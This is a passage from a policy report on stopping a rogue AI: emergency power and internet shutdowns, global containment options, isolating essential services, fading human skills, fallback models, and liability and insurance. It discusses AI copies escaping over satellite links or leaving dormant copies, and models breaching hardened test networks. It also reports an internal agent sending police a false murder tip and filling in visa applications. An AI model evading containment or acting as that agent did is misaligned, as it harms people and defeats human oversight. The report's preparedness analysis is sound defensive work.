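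In theory, those last two words could cover a rogue AI, but the department has used this authority to keep electricity flowing. Between 2000 and October 2026 it responded to 39 events, 23 of them storms, heatwaves or other bad weather. Most of its orders required particular power stations to run, delayed their closure or connected the Texas grid to its neighbours. The Congressional Research Service found no order on the department's website that required a generator to reduce its output, and an order to stop supplying a customer would be just as unusual.

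A September 2026 ruling makes the broad reading harder to defend. The federal appeals court in Washington threw out an order that had delayed the closure of a coal-fired power station in Michigan. It held that the law covers a risk to the grid's reliability that needs an immediate response specifically from the department. An agent attacking power stations might pose such a risk, but one stealing from hospitals wouldn't. For cyberattacks on the grid, the department also has a separate power, added by Congress in 2015, that depends on a declaration by the president.

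The department does use section 202(c) on data centres, but to prevent blackouts. On 11 October 2026, PJM, which runs the high-voltage grid in all or part of thirteen states and the District of Columbia, asked for help because it expected high demand while many power stations and transmission lines were closed for maintenance. The department issued the order the next day, and it was in force from 13 to 16 October. Combs (2026), in *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres*, describes it as letting a distributor, evidently PJM, direct "large-load customers" to backup power if needed. The Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Secures Mid-Atlantic Grid Ahead of Anticipated Stressed System Conditions* (2026) adds that PJM could do this only as a last resort, just before or during the most serious level of grid emergency, when operators may have to start cutting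 off customers.

Such an order relieves the grid but leaves the computers running. If a data centre that draws 100 megawatts switches to its own generators, PJM has 100 megawatts more for homes and shops, and any AI system in the data centre keeps working. An earlier order for the same region, the Department of Energy's *PJM Interconnection, L.L.C. Order No. 202-26-33A Regarding Backup Generation Resources* (2026), describes the aim as using backup generation "instead of grid power". It covered data centres, including the largest, for four days in July. It exempted hospitals, defence sites, emergency call centres, water treatment plants and similar facilities.

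PJM said it had nearly used its authority on the evening of 2 July. The Congressional Research Service says it is unclear how much backup generation has run under these orders. If grid operators start using the orders regularly, data centres will get more practice at running without the grid. That would help prevent blackouts, but it would also make a power cut even less effective against a rogue AI.

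A real shutdown authority could copy the reporting rule in the July order, which gave PJM a day to send the department a list of every backup resource it had told to run. A grid operator that knows which large sites have generators, how much fuel they hold and whom to call at night could save officials hours in an emergency. Congress would still have to give someone the authority to order the computers shut down.

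### Shutting down a country's internet

Cutting networks leaves an AI system running but unable to reach anyone. It also preserves evidence in the computers' working memory, which cutting the power would erase. Isolating a single building is difficult because every connection has to be found, and data centres tend to buy service from several companies so that one broken cable doesn't cut them off.

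Governments have tried to cut whole countries off from the internet, usually to suppress protest. In Egypt, shortly after midnight on 28 January 2011, the main internet providers disconnected from the global network one after another, in well under an hour, by withdrawing their routes. Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce which addresses they can reach. When a network withdraws its announcements, other networks can no longer reach it, even though its machines still work. About nine in ten Egyptian networks became unreachable. One provider, which served the stock exchange, stayed online for three more days. The shutdown lasted five days, and the OECD estimated its direct cost at no less than $90 million, excluding indirect losses to business.

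Iran took about a day to cut its internet connections in November 2019, which left traffic at roughly 5% of its normal level. The government had already built a domestic network that kept banks and official websites running, which limited the damage and helped officials sustain the shutdown for about a week. When the Taliban cut Afghanistan's fibre-optic service in September 2025, traffic fell to about 1% of its usual level. Phone service failed too, because it relied on the same cables. Airlines cancelled flights, banks couldn't operate normally, and United Nations staff fell back on radio and a few satellite links. The authorities restored service after about two days.

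These cases show that a government can disconnect most of a country within a day if a few companies or cables carry its traffic and the companies obey. The United States has far more networks, and its government doesn't control them. Even the most thorough shutdowns left gaps, which matter more when the target is software, because a model can escape over a single satellite dish, while protesters can't organise a large march over a handful of them. At 100 megabits a second, which a household satellite service can reach, the 1,000-gigabyte file would take about 22 hours to send.

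A national internet shutdown also leaves computers inside the country running, and an AI system could keep spreading among them over a domestic network like Iran's. A shutdown might still be worth considering for a small country hosting a dangerous system with no copies elsewhere, because it would delay the first copy from leaving the country. In the United States, it would do enormous damage for a doubtful gain.

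### Worldwide measures

In the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) assumes a much worse situation, in which a rogue AI has spread or is about to spread around the world and imminently threatens humanity and the survival of the US government. Vermeer examines three responses that the United States might be able to launch alone and at short notice, and doubts all of them.

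One option is to shut down the internet everywhere. The largest carriers, known as Tier 1 networks, could in principle all withdraw their routes, as Egypt's providers did, which would make nearly the whole internet unreachable. But there is no published list of these carriers, and most are probably based outside the United States. Monitoring systems would detect the change and might reverse it automatically. A capable AI might also build new routes through smaller networks that it controlled.

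The domain name system, which translates names such as a company's web address into numerical addresses, is an easier target. Twelve organisations, nine of them headquartered in the United States, operate its 13 root servers. If all the root servers stopped, however, other computers would keep using their saved copies of the records, and most lookups would fail only after about a day. Software that already had the numerical addresses wouldn't need the system, so the shutdown would affect people most, because they rely on names.

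Officials could also attack the internet's physical connections. More than 1,000 exchange points link the world's networks, and over 600 undersea cables are active or planned. Vermeer estimates that disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and certain groups of cables could disrupt a significant majority of traffic. Satellites, private cables and direct links between companies would carry some of the remaining traffic. Disconnecting everything would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites, and almost every government would have to agree.

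Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would then have to track down each copy without using the internet to coordinate. The shutdown would also disrupt banking, traffic control, public safety, military operations and the control systems of power and water plants. Vermeer expects massive economic harm and significant harm to human well-being unless societies have prepared.

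The most violent option is a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, in which the United States would detonate nuclear weapons above the atmosphere to induce damaging voltages in electronics below. At its strongest, the field could reach 50,000 volts per metre, enough to put 500 volts across a one-centimetre antenna and perhaps destroy small components connected to it. But a windowless building with metal sides would cut the field inside to about a tenth, and large data centres are often built much like this. The power lines outside are much more exposed. A pulse might therefore wreck the electricity supply that people depend on while leaving many of the target computers intact, with their own generators to power them.

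This method would also take many explosions, because each would produce a strong field over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Vermeer calculates that it would take 50 to 100 to cover the mainland United States, and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. They couldn't all happen at once, because the atmosphere needs an unknown amount of time to recover between them. Other nuclear powers would see what looked like a surprise attack, and might retaliate before anyone had persuaded them that the target was an AI system. Vermeer suggests that if officials could identify specific targets, they would do better to cut the power to a group of data centres or a region.

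The remaining option is to send specialised AI against the rogue one. Vermeer discusses "digital vermin", which would spread through networks and compete with the rogue AI for computing power, and hunter/killer programs, which would seek it out and attack it. Both could be far more precise than a blackout, but they are speculative, they might not work against a sophisticated opponent, and people could lose control of them too. A much simpler program went wrong in this way in August 2003, when somebody released Welchia, a worm that removed another worm, Blaster, and tried to install Microsoft's fix. Welchia generated so much traffic while looking for machines to repair that it disrupted US Navy and Marine Corps networks.

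Vermeer concludes that prevention matters most and that governments should coordinate before a crisis. Preparation could address some of the obstacles. For example, operators could rehearse disconnecting the main exchanges, and governments could agree on a way to warn one another. But even with planning, an electromagnetic pulse would damage electronics indiscriminately, and files could still travel over satellite links.

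### Which systems a cut could stop

Cutting the power would be a poor way to stop a model that its developer runs as an online service. As Axios points out, powerful AI systems run across many computers, so there is no single plug to pull. A large model may run in several data centres that also serve banks and hospitals. The developer can stop it faster and more precisely, as Anthropic did within a few hours in June. If the developer refused, a court order to the developer and its cloud providers would still do less damage than a blackout. Physical disconnection would make sense only if the developer had lost control of its own systems.

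A physical shutdown is most likely to work on a private copy in a known building. Officials should probably cut the networks first, so that the system can't copy itself elsewhere when it detects the power failing. They could then cut power to the right cabinets at a point between the computers and the backup supply. Doing both almost simultaneously would require network companies, the building's operator and the police to coordinate without sending messages over systems the AI might be reading. Nobody has publicly shown that this works under realistic conditions, but the operation is small enough to rehearse at one site.

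The chances of stopping an AI system drop quickly once copies have crossed borders. If officials had a 90% chance of stopping each of ten copies in different places, they would have only a 35% chance of stopping all ten, assuming the attempts were independent. A single surviving copy could start spreading again. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues) describes a RAND exercise based on a large cyberattack that might have been the work of a rogue AI. Many participants thought that if a rogue AI was responsible, an effective response might be nearly impossible because the attack had spread so widely. Cutting off some of the copies could still be worthwhile if each one was doing harm or if the system needed a lot of computing power to be dangerous. It would also allow time for the participants' other priorities, which included a response plan and more resilient infrastructure.

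None of these measures can completely stop an open-weight model, because nobody can recall every copy and a power cut doesn't erase a disk. Police could disconnect a criminal group using the model, as they would if it were using any other software. But the group could start again wherever it found another copy and enough chips, so potential victims would have to rely mainly on their own defences.

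## Could essential services keep running without AI?

When nobody can stop a dangerous AI system, or when stopping it means switching off software that hospitals and utilities use, the harm depends on how well those services can run without AI. An operator can prepare by cutting the connections through which the system might reach its service, and by keeping enough people who know how to run the service with little or no AI.

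Isolating a service from the network works only if skilled people can take over, because the connections an intruder uses also carry things the service needs. Suppose a hospital uses a model in a distant data centre to read scans and plan operations. Disconnecting the hospital from the internet protects its records from an intruder, but it also cuts off the model, and patients then depend on how fast the radiologists can work. Skilled staff need isolation too, since an intruder who still has access can undo their corrections or show them false readings. An engineer can disconnect the hospital in a minute, but replacing its radiologists would take years if it had stopped training them.

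### Ways to seal off a service

Every form of isolation costs something on ordinary days, which tempts operators to make exceptions.

| Measure | What it stops | What can still get through | Cost in normal operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate network zones with firewalls between them | An intruder in the office network going straight to the control equipment | Anyone who finds a mistake in the firewall or has a real employee's password | Slower data sharing; staff to maintain the rules |
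| Air gap (no network connection at all) | Remote access | Infected memory sticks and laptops; a dishonest employee | Engineers carry in every update by hand and can't make repairs remotely |
| One-way data link | Commands from outside | Anything that arrives with an update by another route | No remote repairs; a separate process for updates |
| Islanding of a power grid | Disturbances that spread from the rest of the grid | Malicious code already in the island's own controls | Local power stations, which may be expensive to keep ready |
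| Manual controls | False commands from a computer | Human error; false readings from digital instruments | Trained staff within reach of every site |

A one-way data link, or data diode, has a light source at one end of an optical fibre and a light sensor at the other. A power station can send its readings out through the fibre, but nothing can come back because the far end has no transmitter. The sender can't receive confirmation that data arrived, so it may send important data several times. US nuclear regulators recommend one-way links between a reactor's most critical systems and its less protected networks.

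Such a link also limits how an operator can use an AI system. An agent that adjusts power stations by itself has to send commands, so it can't work from the receiving side of a data diode. It could still receive the readings and advise a person, who would decide what to do and enter the commands by hand. This is slower, but it gives the person regular practice at controlling the stations.

The protection an air gap gives depends on the habits of the people who work behind it. Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010, damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges whose controls had no internet connection. It probably reached the controls on removable drives.

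Islanding separates part of a power grid from the rest. Supply and demand on a grid have to match from second to second, so an island needs its own power stations and a way to reduce demand. If a town uses 100 megawatts and its local stations can produce 80, operators have to cut off customers using 20 megawatts almost immediately, or the island is likely to go dark. At least one station must also be able to set the island's frequency by itself, which many wind and solar farms can't do. The Danish island of Bornholm, with about 40,000 people, has run this way when its undersea cable to Sweden failed. Islanding would help if an attack on a neighbouring region was destabilising the whole grid, but it would not remove an intruder from the island's own control systems.

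### A hardened network that did not hold

Firewalls depend entirely on software, and AI systems have become much better at getting past software defences. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into the British institute's hardest simulated company network without human help in every completed run. The network, called Zero Energy, had stronger security than the institute's earlier test networks and, unlike them, no planted way in.

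Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the institute spent five months on the network, which it built with the security firm SpecterOps. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, at a median of 42.6 hours and $429. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the July break-in at Hugging Face, failed every time.

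The test conditions favoured the attacker. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what a member of the public could do with them. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. Staff at a real utility might notice an intruder within fifteen hours and disconnect the affected machines. That is a reason to have people on duty at night, but the test couldn't measure how much they would help.

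Even with those allowances, progress has been fast. In April the AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the institute's earlier company-network test, a 32-step attack on a weakly defended target, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later version of the model also broke into a simulated industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts. This second test more closely resembles an attack on a power station or waterworks, where the danger comes from what the equipment does.

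An operator that relies only on firewalls assumes that nobody will find a mistake in the software, its settings or the passwords behind it. The designers of Zero Energy tried to leave no way in, but the Astra models found one, so it is safer to assume that a capable system can eventually cross any boundary made only of software. Hacking skill doesn't help against a physical barrier, such as a missing cable or a fibre that carries light in only one direction, although an attacker might still get around it by deceiving an employee or tampering with an update.

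The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cybersecurity agency, responded the same day with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), in which Peter Haigh argues that progress in frontier models changes the risk calculation for every organisation. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) summarises the agency's advice as exposing less to the internet and installing security fixes within hours. An operator whose engineers carry updates across an air gap would struggle to install fixes that quickly. It can accept slower fixes because fewer attackers can reach its equipment, but the equipment will be easier to damage if one does.

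Real-world attacks have lagged behind what AI models have done in tests. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that the models that hacked real systems during testing over the summer, including Google's, mostly got in by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. But by late September, nobody had observed a rise in cyberattacks to match the record number of security fixes software makers were issuing.

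### Restoring power by hand in Ukraine

The best-known example of people taking over from compromised controls is the attack on Ukraine's electricity supply on 23 December 2015. Human attackers opened circuit breakers at more than 50 substations belonging to three regional utilities, cutting power to about 225,000 customers. CyOTE's *Ukraine Energy Sector Cyber Attack 2015 Precursor Analysis Report* (2025), a case study from a US programme on industrial equipment security, traces their preparations back to May 2014, when deceptive emails probably gave them their first access.

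Workers at the Ukrainian utilities watched helplessly as attackers opened the breakers, according to *Inside the Ukrainian hack that put U.S. grid on high alert* (Sobczak and Behr, 2016). The attackers had taken over the computers that staff used to operate the grid. They also wiped machines and disabled equipment that carried commands to the substations, so the control rooms couldn't simply close the breakers again.

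The utilities switched to manual operation. Crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, and power returned within about one to six hours, depending on the area. At one utility, Kyivoblenergo, the attack disconnected 30 substations for three hours, according to *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) by SANS, a security training organisation, and E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's centre for sharing threat information.

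Recovering the control systems took far longer than restoring the power. Two months later, the utilities were still operating under constraints, and crews had to do work that the computers had done before. Such work can require many people. For example, keeping two workers at each of 50 substations around the clock, in three shifts, would take 300 people, not counting cover for days off.

Ukraine's older equipment helped it recover, because the breakers had handles and the crews still knew how to use them. Kim Zetter, who investigated the attack for Wired, reported in 2016 that many American grid control systems had no manual backup, so an attack in the United States might be harder to recover from. A 2019 US law set up a pilot programme to study, among other things, whether utilities could protect their most important equipment with analogue devices and manual controls.

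A hostile AI system could be harder to outlast than the 2015 attackers, who did not keep cutting the power once crews had restored it. Gruetzemacher warns that a contained system might leave dormant copies on other devices and start again as soon as people reconnect those devices. Operators would then have to stay in manual mode until somebody had searched the network, even if power had already been restored.

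### Hospitals and factories on paper

Ireland's public health service had to work without most of its computers for weeks after criminals encrypted files across its network on 14 May 2021. The service shut down all its IT systems to stop the damage from spreading. This was isolation in the sense used here, and it cut off staff at thousands of sites from patient records, scans and laboratory systems.

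Doctors and nurses used pen and paper, and laboratories phoned through urgent results. Outpatient appointments fell by as much as 80% in some areas, and hospitals sent some radiotherapy patients to private clinics. The attackers released a decryption tool after six days, but the health service didn't finish decrypting its servers until 21 September, 130 days after the attack. A plan to work on paper for a weekend would have covered little of the disruption.

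Factories can fall back on paper too. In March 2019 a cyberattack on the Norwegian aluminium company Norsk Hydro affected about 22,000 computers at 170 sites. The company refused to pay a ransom, and its 35,000 employees worked with printed orders and manual controls while specialists rebuilt the network. Production in the worst-affected business, which shapes aluminium into parts, fell to roughly half its normal level in the first days. The attack cost the company more than $50 million.

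At some Norsk Hydro plants, retired workers came back to show their former colleagues how to run the machines. Having these retirees available cost the company nothing, but it was a matter of luck, and there would be fewer of them every year. A company that automated a job in 2026 could probably still find people in 2030 who remembered doing it. By 2045 most of them would have retired, and many would have forgotten the details.

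In both cases staff lost records and communications but kept their professional judgement. An Irish radiologist without a computer network could still read a scan. If hospitals come to use AI to read scans, losing the software will also take away some of that judgement, which pen and paper can't replace.

### How quickly skills fade

Researchers have looked for signs, in several studies, that people lose an ability when software takes over part of it. In medicine, the study that has attracted the most attention is one that Budzyń and colleagues published in August 2025. They compared colonoscopies at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced an AI tool that highlights suspicious growths on the screen. They counted only examinations that doctors had done without the tool, and measured the share of patients in whom the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn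 into cancer.

In the three months before doctors began using the tool, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4%. In the three months afterwards, they used it in some examinations but not others, and found adenomas in 145 of the 648 patients examined without it, or 22.4%. That is six fewer patients in every hundred (95% confidence interval about two to eleven). Each of the 19 doctors had already performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

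The study was observational, so something other than lost skill may have caused part of the drop. The centres did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the first, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The patients could also have differed. Even with the tool switched on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than before they had the tool. A loss of unaided skill wouldn't obviously explain that, which suggests that the workload or the patients changed. The study is a reason to measure the effect properly, over more than three months, but it is too weak to predict how much skill a hospital would lose.

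Airlines have long relied on automation. In 2014 Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator while varying how much automation they could use. The pilots' hand-flying and instrument-scanning skills held up fairly well, even when they seldom practised them. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. In 2016 Haslbeck and Hoermann reported on 126 pilots who flew a precision approach by hand in a simulator. Short-haul pilots, who land more often, did better than long-haul pilots, and recent practice seemed to matter more than total experience.

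The manual skills of a surgeon or a crane driver may therefore last longer than their judgement about when to act. That would be a problem for AI fallbacks, because people increasingly hand judgement over to models.

A related problem in programming is that beginners may never acquire the skill at all. In a randomised trial published in January 2026, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete tasks with a software library that was new to them. Those with an AI assistant scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without one. The widest gap was in debugging, the skill a team would need most if its assistant went offline or left faulty code behind. Participants who asked the assistant for explanations did better than those who let it write everything. The trial covered a single short session, so it is weak evidence about effects over a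 whole career.

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues studied an accounting firm that had stopped using software that automated its bookkeeping for fixed assets, such as buildings and machines. The accountants discovered only after the software was switched off that they no longer understood some of the work well enough to do it themselves. They rebuilt the knowledge together, but a hospital or utility that had to stop using an AI model within the hour would not have time to do that.

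Gruetzemacher goes further and counts lost skills as one way people could lose control of AI by accident, with no hostile system involved. A society that could no longer grow food or run its infrastructure without AI might be unable to switch the AI off, even if everyone agreed that it should. None of these studies shows anything close to that, but they suggest that some skills fade within months or years, and employers would see little sign of it while the software kept working.

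### A weaker model in reserve

Keeping people ready for every task would be expensive, so some proposals would use other software first. In one approach, called safe fallback, an AI company and its customers would prepare a substitute before any emergency. This would usually be a weaker model that people have good reason to trust, or older software that doesn't use AI. If the company or a regulator stopped the main model, the substitute would take over its most important work until someone fixed the fault.

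Suppose a bank uses a frontier model to detect fraudulent payments, and the developer learns that copies of the model are cooperating with criminals. The developer would send the bank's requests to an earlier model, using instructions the two companies had already tested on it. The bank would call in extra staff and have a person approve payments above a lower limit than usual. Less urgent work, such as drafting letters, could stop. Both companies would have agreed in advance on these steps and on how long each task could go without any software.

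If the fault is in the model alone, an older model can often run on the chips that the stopped one was using, so the developer may not need a second set. But if investigators suspect that an agent has taken over the data centre, the fallback has to run somewhere else, on machines and with passwords that the agent has never been able to access. Somebody would have to pay for those machines while they sat idle.

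Notion improvised a fallback in June when it moved its agents from Claude Fable 5 to Claude Opus 4.8, which may have had the same dangerous ability. Any substitute from the same family could share the original's faults, because two models from one developer may have been trained on much of the same data and in similar ways. A trick that gets past one model's safeguards may also work on the other. A model from a different company is less likely to share a particular fault, but customers would have to adapt their instructions to it and test it separately. Older software without AI is even more independent. Simple rules for blocking payments can't collude with AI models, though they will stop more honest customers and miss more thieves.

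The fallback also has to do the job well enough. A model one generation old might be a tolerable replacement, but if a developer discovered a flaw in every model from the past five years, it would have to offer an older one, so weak that customers no longer designed their work around it. The fallback might also have to operate on a network that a stronger system was attacking. The Department of Energy's Mjölnir AI Testbed could help utilities choose a fallback. It shows how models for energy systems behave during failures and attacks, and lets users compare them on the same terms.

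Under the U.S. House draft of the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary of Homeland Security must consider milder steps, such as moving an operation that depends on an AI system "to a backup system or an earlier version". The Secretary must also consider whether such measures could disrupt critical infrastructure. Neither passage requires a company to build a backup, and the list of actions that the Secretary can expressly order in an emergency doesn't include switching to one. The list is open-ended, so a government lawyer could argue that an order to switch would be a proportionate response. But the order would be of little use if nobody had prepared a backup.

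The draft's duties also fall on the company that supplies the AI, so it could require a developer to keep an earlier model ready but could not require a hospital to keep radiologists. Users would learn of a shutdown from the notice the developer must send after receiving the order, and that notice might arrive at about the time the system stops. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) points out that a sudden shutdown would threaten business continuity unless customers had a second system that could take over immediately.

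### Paying for people who are rarely needed

The organisation that runs a service is best placed to maintain the capacity to work without AI, because it employs the staff and knows which tasks can't wait. But it also has good reasons to cut that capacity. Spare staff cost money every year, and a rival without them can charge less until an emergency comes. Much of the harm in an emergency then falls on patients or customers. Managers may also expect to hire temporary staff in a crisis, which works if one hospital loses its software but not if every hospital using the same model loses it on the same day.

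Keeping staff in practice does not ensure that there are enough of them to do the work without AI. Suppose a radiologist needs ten minutes to read a scan alone and five with AI. A department with 100 scans a day then needs 500 minutes of reading time. If its radiologists read ten of those scans unaided to stay in practice, it needs 550 minutes, or 10% more. Without AI, all 100 scans would take 1,000 minutes. With only 550 minutes available, the radiologists could read 55 scans, and 45 patients a day would have to wait. Hospitals could reduce that number with overtime or by postponing routine scans, so a realistic fallback would aim to cover urgent cases first.

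Unaided practice can also harm patients if the AI is better than the doctor, because a doctor working alone is more likely to miss a cancer. To reduce this risk, the doctor could read the scan first and the AI could check it afterwards. The patient would get both opinions, but the hospital would save less time than it had hoped. Doctors could also keep up their skills on simulators, as pilots do, though this works only if the simulated cases resemble real ones.

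In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Brian Jackson (2026) of RAND makes a commercial case for preparing for AI failures. He expects damaging AI incidents to become a normal part of business, and argues that the benefit left after their costs matters most in the long run. He reasons that a firm or country that adopted AI later but coped better with failures could overtake one that moved first. He cites a 2026 Deloitte survey in which only one in five companies already using AI reported a mature way of governing autonomous agents.

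Jackson's argument is most convincing for firms that can lose customers to a competitor that kept working. It is weaker for a water company, whose customers can't switch supplier, and for a disaster so rare that no current manager expects to face it. Experience with ordinary cybersecurity doesn't suggest that organisations will prepare voluntarily. In November, NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warned that "tech on the cheap" had left British organisations exposed to AI that can find and exploit longstanding weaknesses, and called for urgent investment in resilience.

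Where societies keep spare capacity, a rule or a public body usually requires it. American hospitals must run their emergency generators under load for at least 30 minutes a month. US airline pilots must have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days to carry passengers, and their training must include flying departures and arrivals by hand. North American grid operators must have a backup for their control centre, and some of the field workers who would help restart the grid after a blackout must have at least two hours of training in that work every two years. The US Navy resumed teaching navigation by the stars around 2015, about a decade after dropping it, partly because it feared cyberattacks on satellite navigation.

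The existing rules mostly cover equipment and tasks from before the spread of AI, so a hospital can pass its generator test even if nobody on the night shift has read a scan without AI for a year. Regulators could extend these duties to work that AI now does. A utility could recover the cost through its customers' bills, as it does for other safety spending. A government could pay hospitals to keep staff in practice or maintain a register of retired specialists willing to return. Gruetzemacher would start with food, medicines and electricity.

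## Can liability and insurance serve as a backstop?

Hospitals and utilities pay for spare staff and backup systems years before an emergency, while a developer whose AI causes one may pay nothing. Liability law can shift some of that cost to the developer, and a developer that expects to pay for the harm its system causes has a financial reason to prevent it. If the developer seeks insurance, the insurer would have money at stake too, so it may demand precautions, charge more for a risky system or refuse to cover it.

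Someone who sues for *negligence* has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care. Under *strict liability*, the company pays no matter how careful it was. *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* (Kahn, 2026) gives the example of a tiger's owner, who has to pay if the animal hurts someone. *Punitive damages* are money a court adds to the victim's compensation to punish and deter.

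Negligence by an AI developer may be hard to prove. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) expects developers to argue that nobody could have foreseen what an autonomous agent did, that they followed accepted professional practice, or that a user who jailbroke the model broke the chain of causation. Under strict liability, the victim would not have to prove that the developer was careless, but would still have to show that the system caused the harm. US courts already apply strict liability to unusually dangerous activities such as blasting with dynamite, to which law professor Gabriel Weil compares frontier AI development in *Your AI Breaks It?*. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) proposes using the same doctrine to decide who pays for break-ins like OpenAI's.

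### The judgment-proof problem

Suppose an AI disaster would cost $500 billion and has a 0.1% chance of happening in any year. The expected loss is $500 million a year. A precaution costing $100 million a year would halve the chance, reducing society's expected losses by $250 million a year. But if the developer can lose at most $50 billion before it goes bankrupt, the precaution would reduce its own expected payments by only $25 million a year, so the developer would decline to take it.

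Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. A company treats any liability larger than its assets as if it were equal to its assets, so it spends too little on safety and may take on projects it would avoid if it had to cover the full loss (Shavell 1986, *The Judgment Proof Problem*).

Under strict liability, only a developer with more than $200 billion to lose would pay for the precaution in this example. Under a negligence rule, $100 billion in assets would be enough, because a developer that takes reasonable care owes nothing, so the precaution would save it the whole expected payment instead of half. Shavell's model gives the same general result, but it assumes that a court knows which precautions were reasonable and can tell whether the company took them.

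In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asked which AI companies could pay $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers might cover for one company. On mid-2025 figures, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily have paid. Smaller companies such as Mistral and Cohere would probably have gone bankrupt, while OpenAI and Anthropic might have raised the money from investors. Their finances have changed a lot since then, but a $500 billion liability would be 25 times the $20 billion Trout considered.

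A company can also limit how much it would lose if it were held liable. In 1990, when Congress was about to remove most dollar limits on liability for oil spills, shipping companies and cargo owners began manoeuvring to reduce their exposure. An AI company could similarly put a risky project in a subsidiary with few assets. Courts sometimes make a parent company pay its subsidiary's debts, but usually only when the parent has abused the legal separation between them.

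### Charging for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil points out that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate. His main proposal is for courts to add punitive damages when a system causes a smaller accident that could have been much worse, so that developers pay for part of a catastrophe before it happens.

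In the example above, the developer would leave $450 billion of the disaster's damage unpaid, or an expected $450 million a year. Suppose the same system also has a 10% chance each year of causing a smaller, related accident. If a court awarded $4.5 billion in punitive damages for each one, the developer would expect to pay the same $450 million a year. Ignoring ordinary compensation for the smaller accident, a precaution that halved both risks would then save the developer $250 million a year, which matches the gain to society.

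The developer might find it cheaper to prevent only the smaller accidents. A filter that halved them but left the risk of disaster unchanged would save it $225 million a year, and the public would get fewer warnings. Weil acknowledged this danger in an online discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. He proposes setting the highest damages for accidents whose prevention would also reduce the catastrophic risk. A court would then need to know how closely the smaller accidents are connected to that risk, as well as the probability of a disaster that never happened. If its estimate of that probability were ten times too high, the developer would owe $45 billion instead of $4.5 billion.

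Such damages would also give companies a reason not to look for accidents. In October 2026 Anthropic revealed that one of its internal agents had tried to fill in US visa applications and sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. Kahn reports that Anthropic told the governments months later, apparently because it had only recently found the events in its logs. A company that faced billions in damages for a near miss might search its logs less thoroughly.

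The constitutional limit on punitive damages is a further obstacle in the United States. The Supreme Court held in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the victim's compensation would be constitutional. If the smaller accident did $50 million of damage, a $4.5 billion award would be 90 times the compensation. Congress could make punitive damages available in more cases, but it could not remove this limit.

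### Compulsory insurance

Weil has since proposed combining punitive damages with strict liability and compulsory insurance. A talk notice from Harvard College (2026) describes requirements that would rise with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities.

Compulsory insurance could solve the problem in the example if insurers could cover the whole loss and check whether the developer had taken the precaution. A fair premium would be $500 million a year without the precaution and $250 million with it, so the developer would spend $100 million to save $250 million. But if insurers couldn't check, the premium would be the same either way and the developer would save nothing by taking the precaution. Shavell shows that compulsory full cover can then weaken the incentive to take precautions, because an uninsured company would at least have its own assets to protect.

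Insurers can check whether a developer encrypts its model weights or rehearses a shutdown. Judging whether a model is misaligned is much harder. METR's reviewers were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

An insurance requirement large enough to change a developer's decision might also be impossible to meet. If the developer in the example had to buy $20 billion of cover on top of the $50 billion it could lose itself, the precaution would save it $35 million a year, still far less than the precaution costs. A larger requirement could also shut out small companies whose projects are worth the risk. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) raises this objection to such rules in general.

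Insurers have a mixed record of reducing risk. Trout cites some that enforced safety codes, audited their customers and paid for safety research, but also others that underpriced risks to win business or encouraged customers to comply superficially and hide information. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, favours requiring only a few major developers to buy insurance, and only against catastrophes. They would buy it from one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by its customers, and could not meet the requirement by insuring themselves through a subsidiary.

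### The nuclear model

The United States has pooled the risk of nuclear accidents since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* explains that the act encouraged private investment by capping each plant owner's liability. Compensation for an accident comes from successive layers of funding.

| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
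| Private insurance | Insurers of the site where the accident happened | $500 million |
| Industry pool | Owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme, up to about $158 million per reactor | About $15 billion |
| Surcharge | The same owners, up to 5% more, or about $7.9 million per reactor | About $750 million |
| Anything beyond that | Congress decides whether to provide more relief | No fixed sum |

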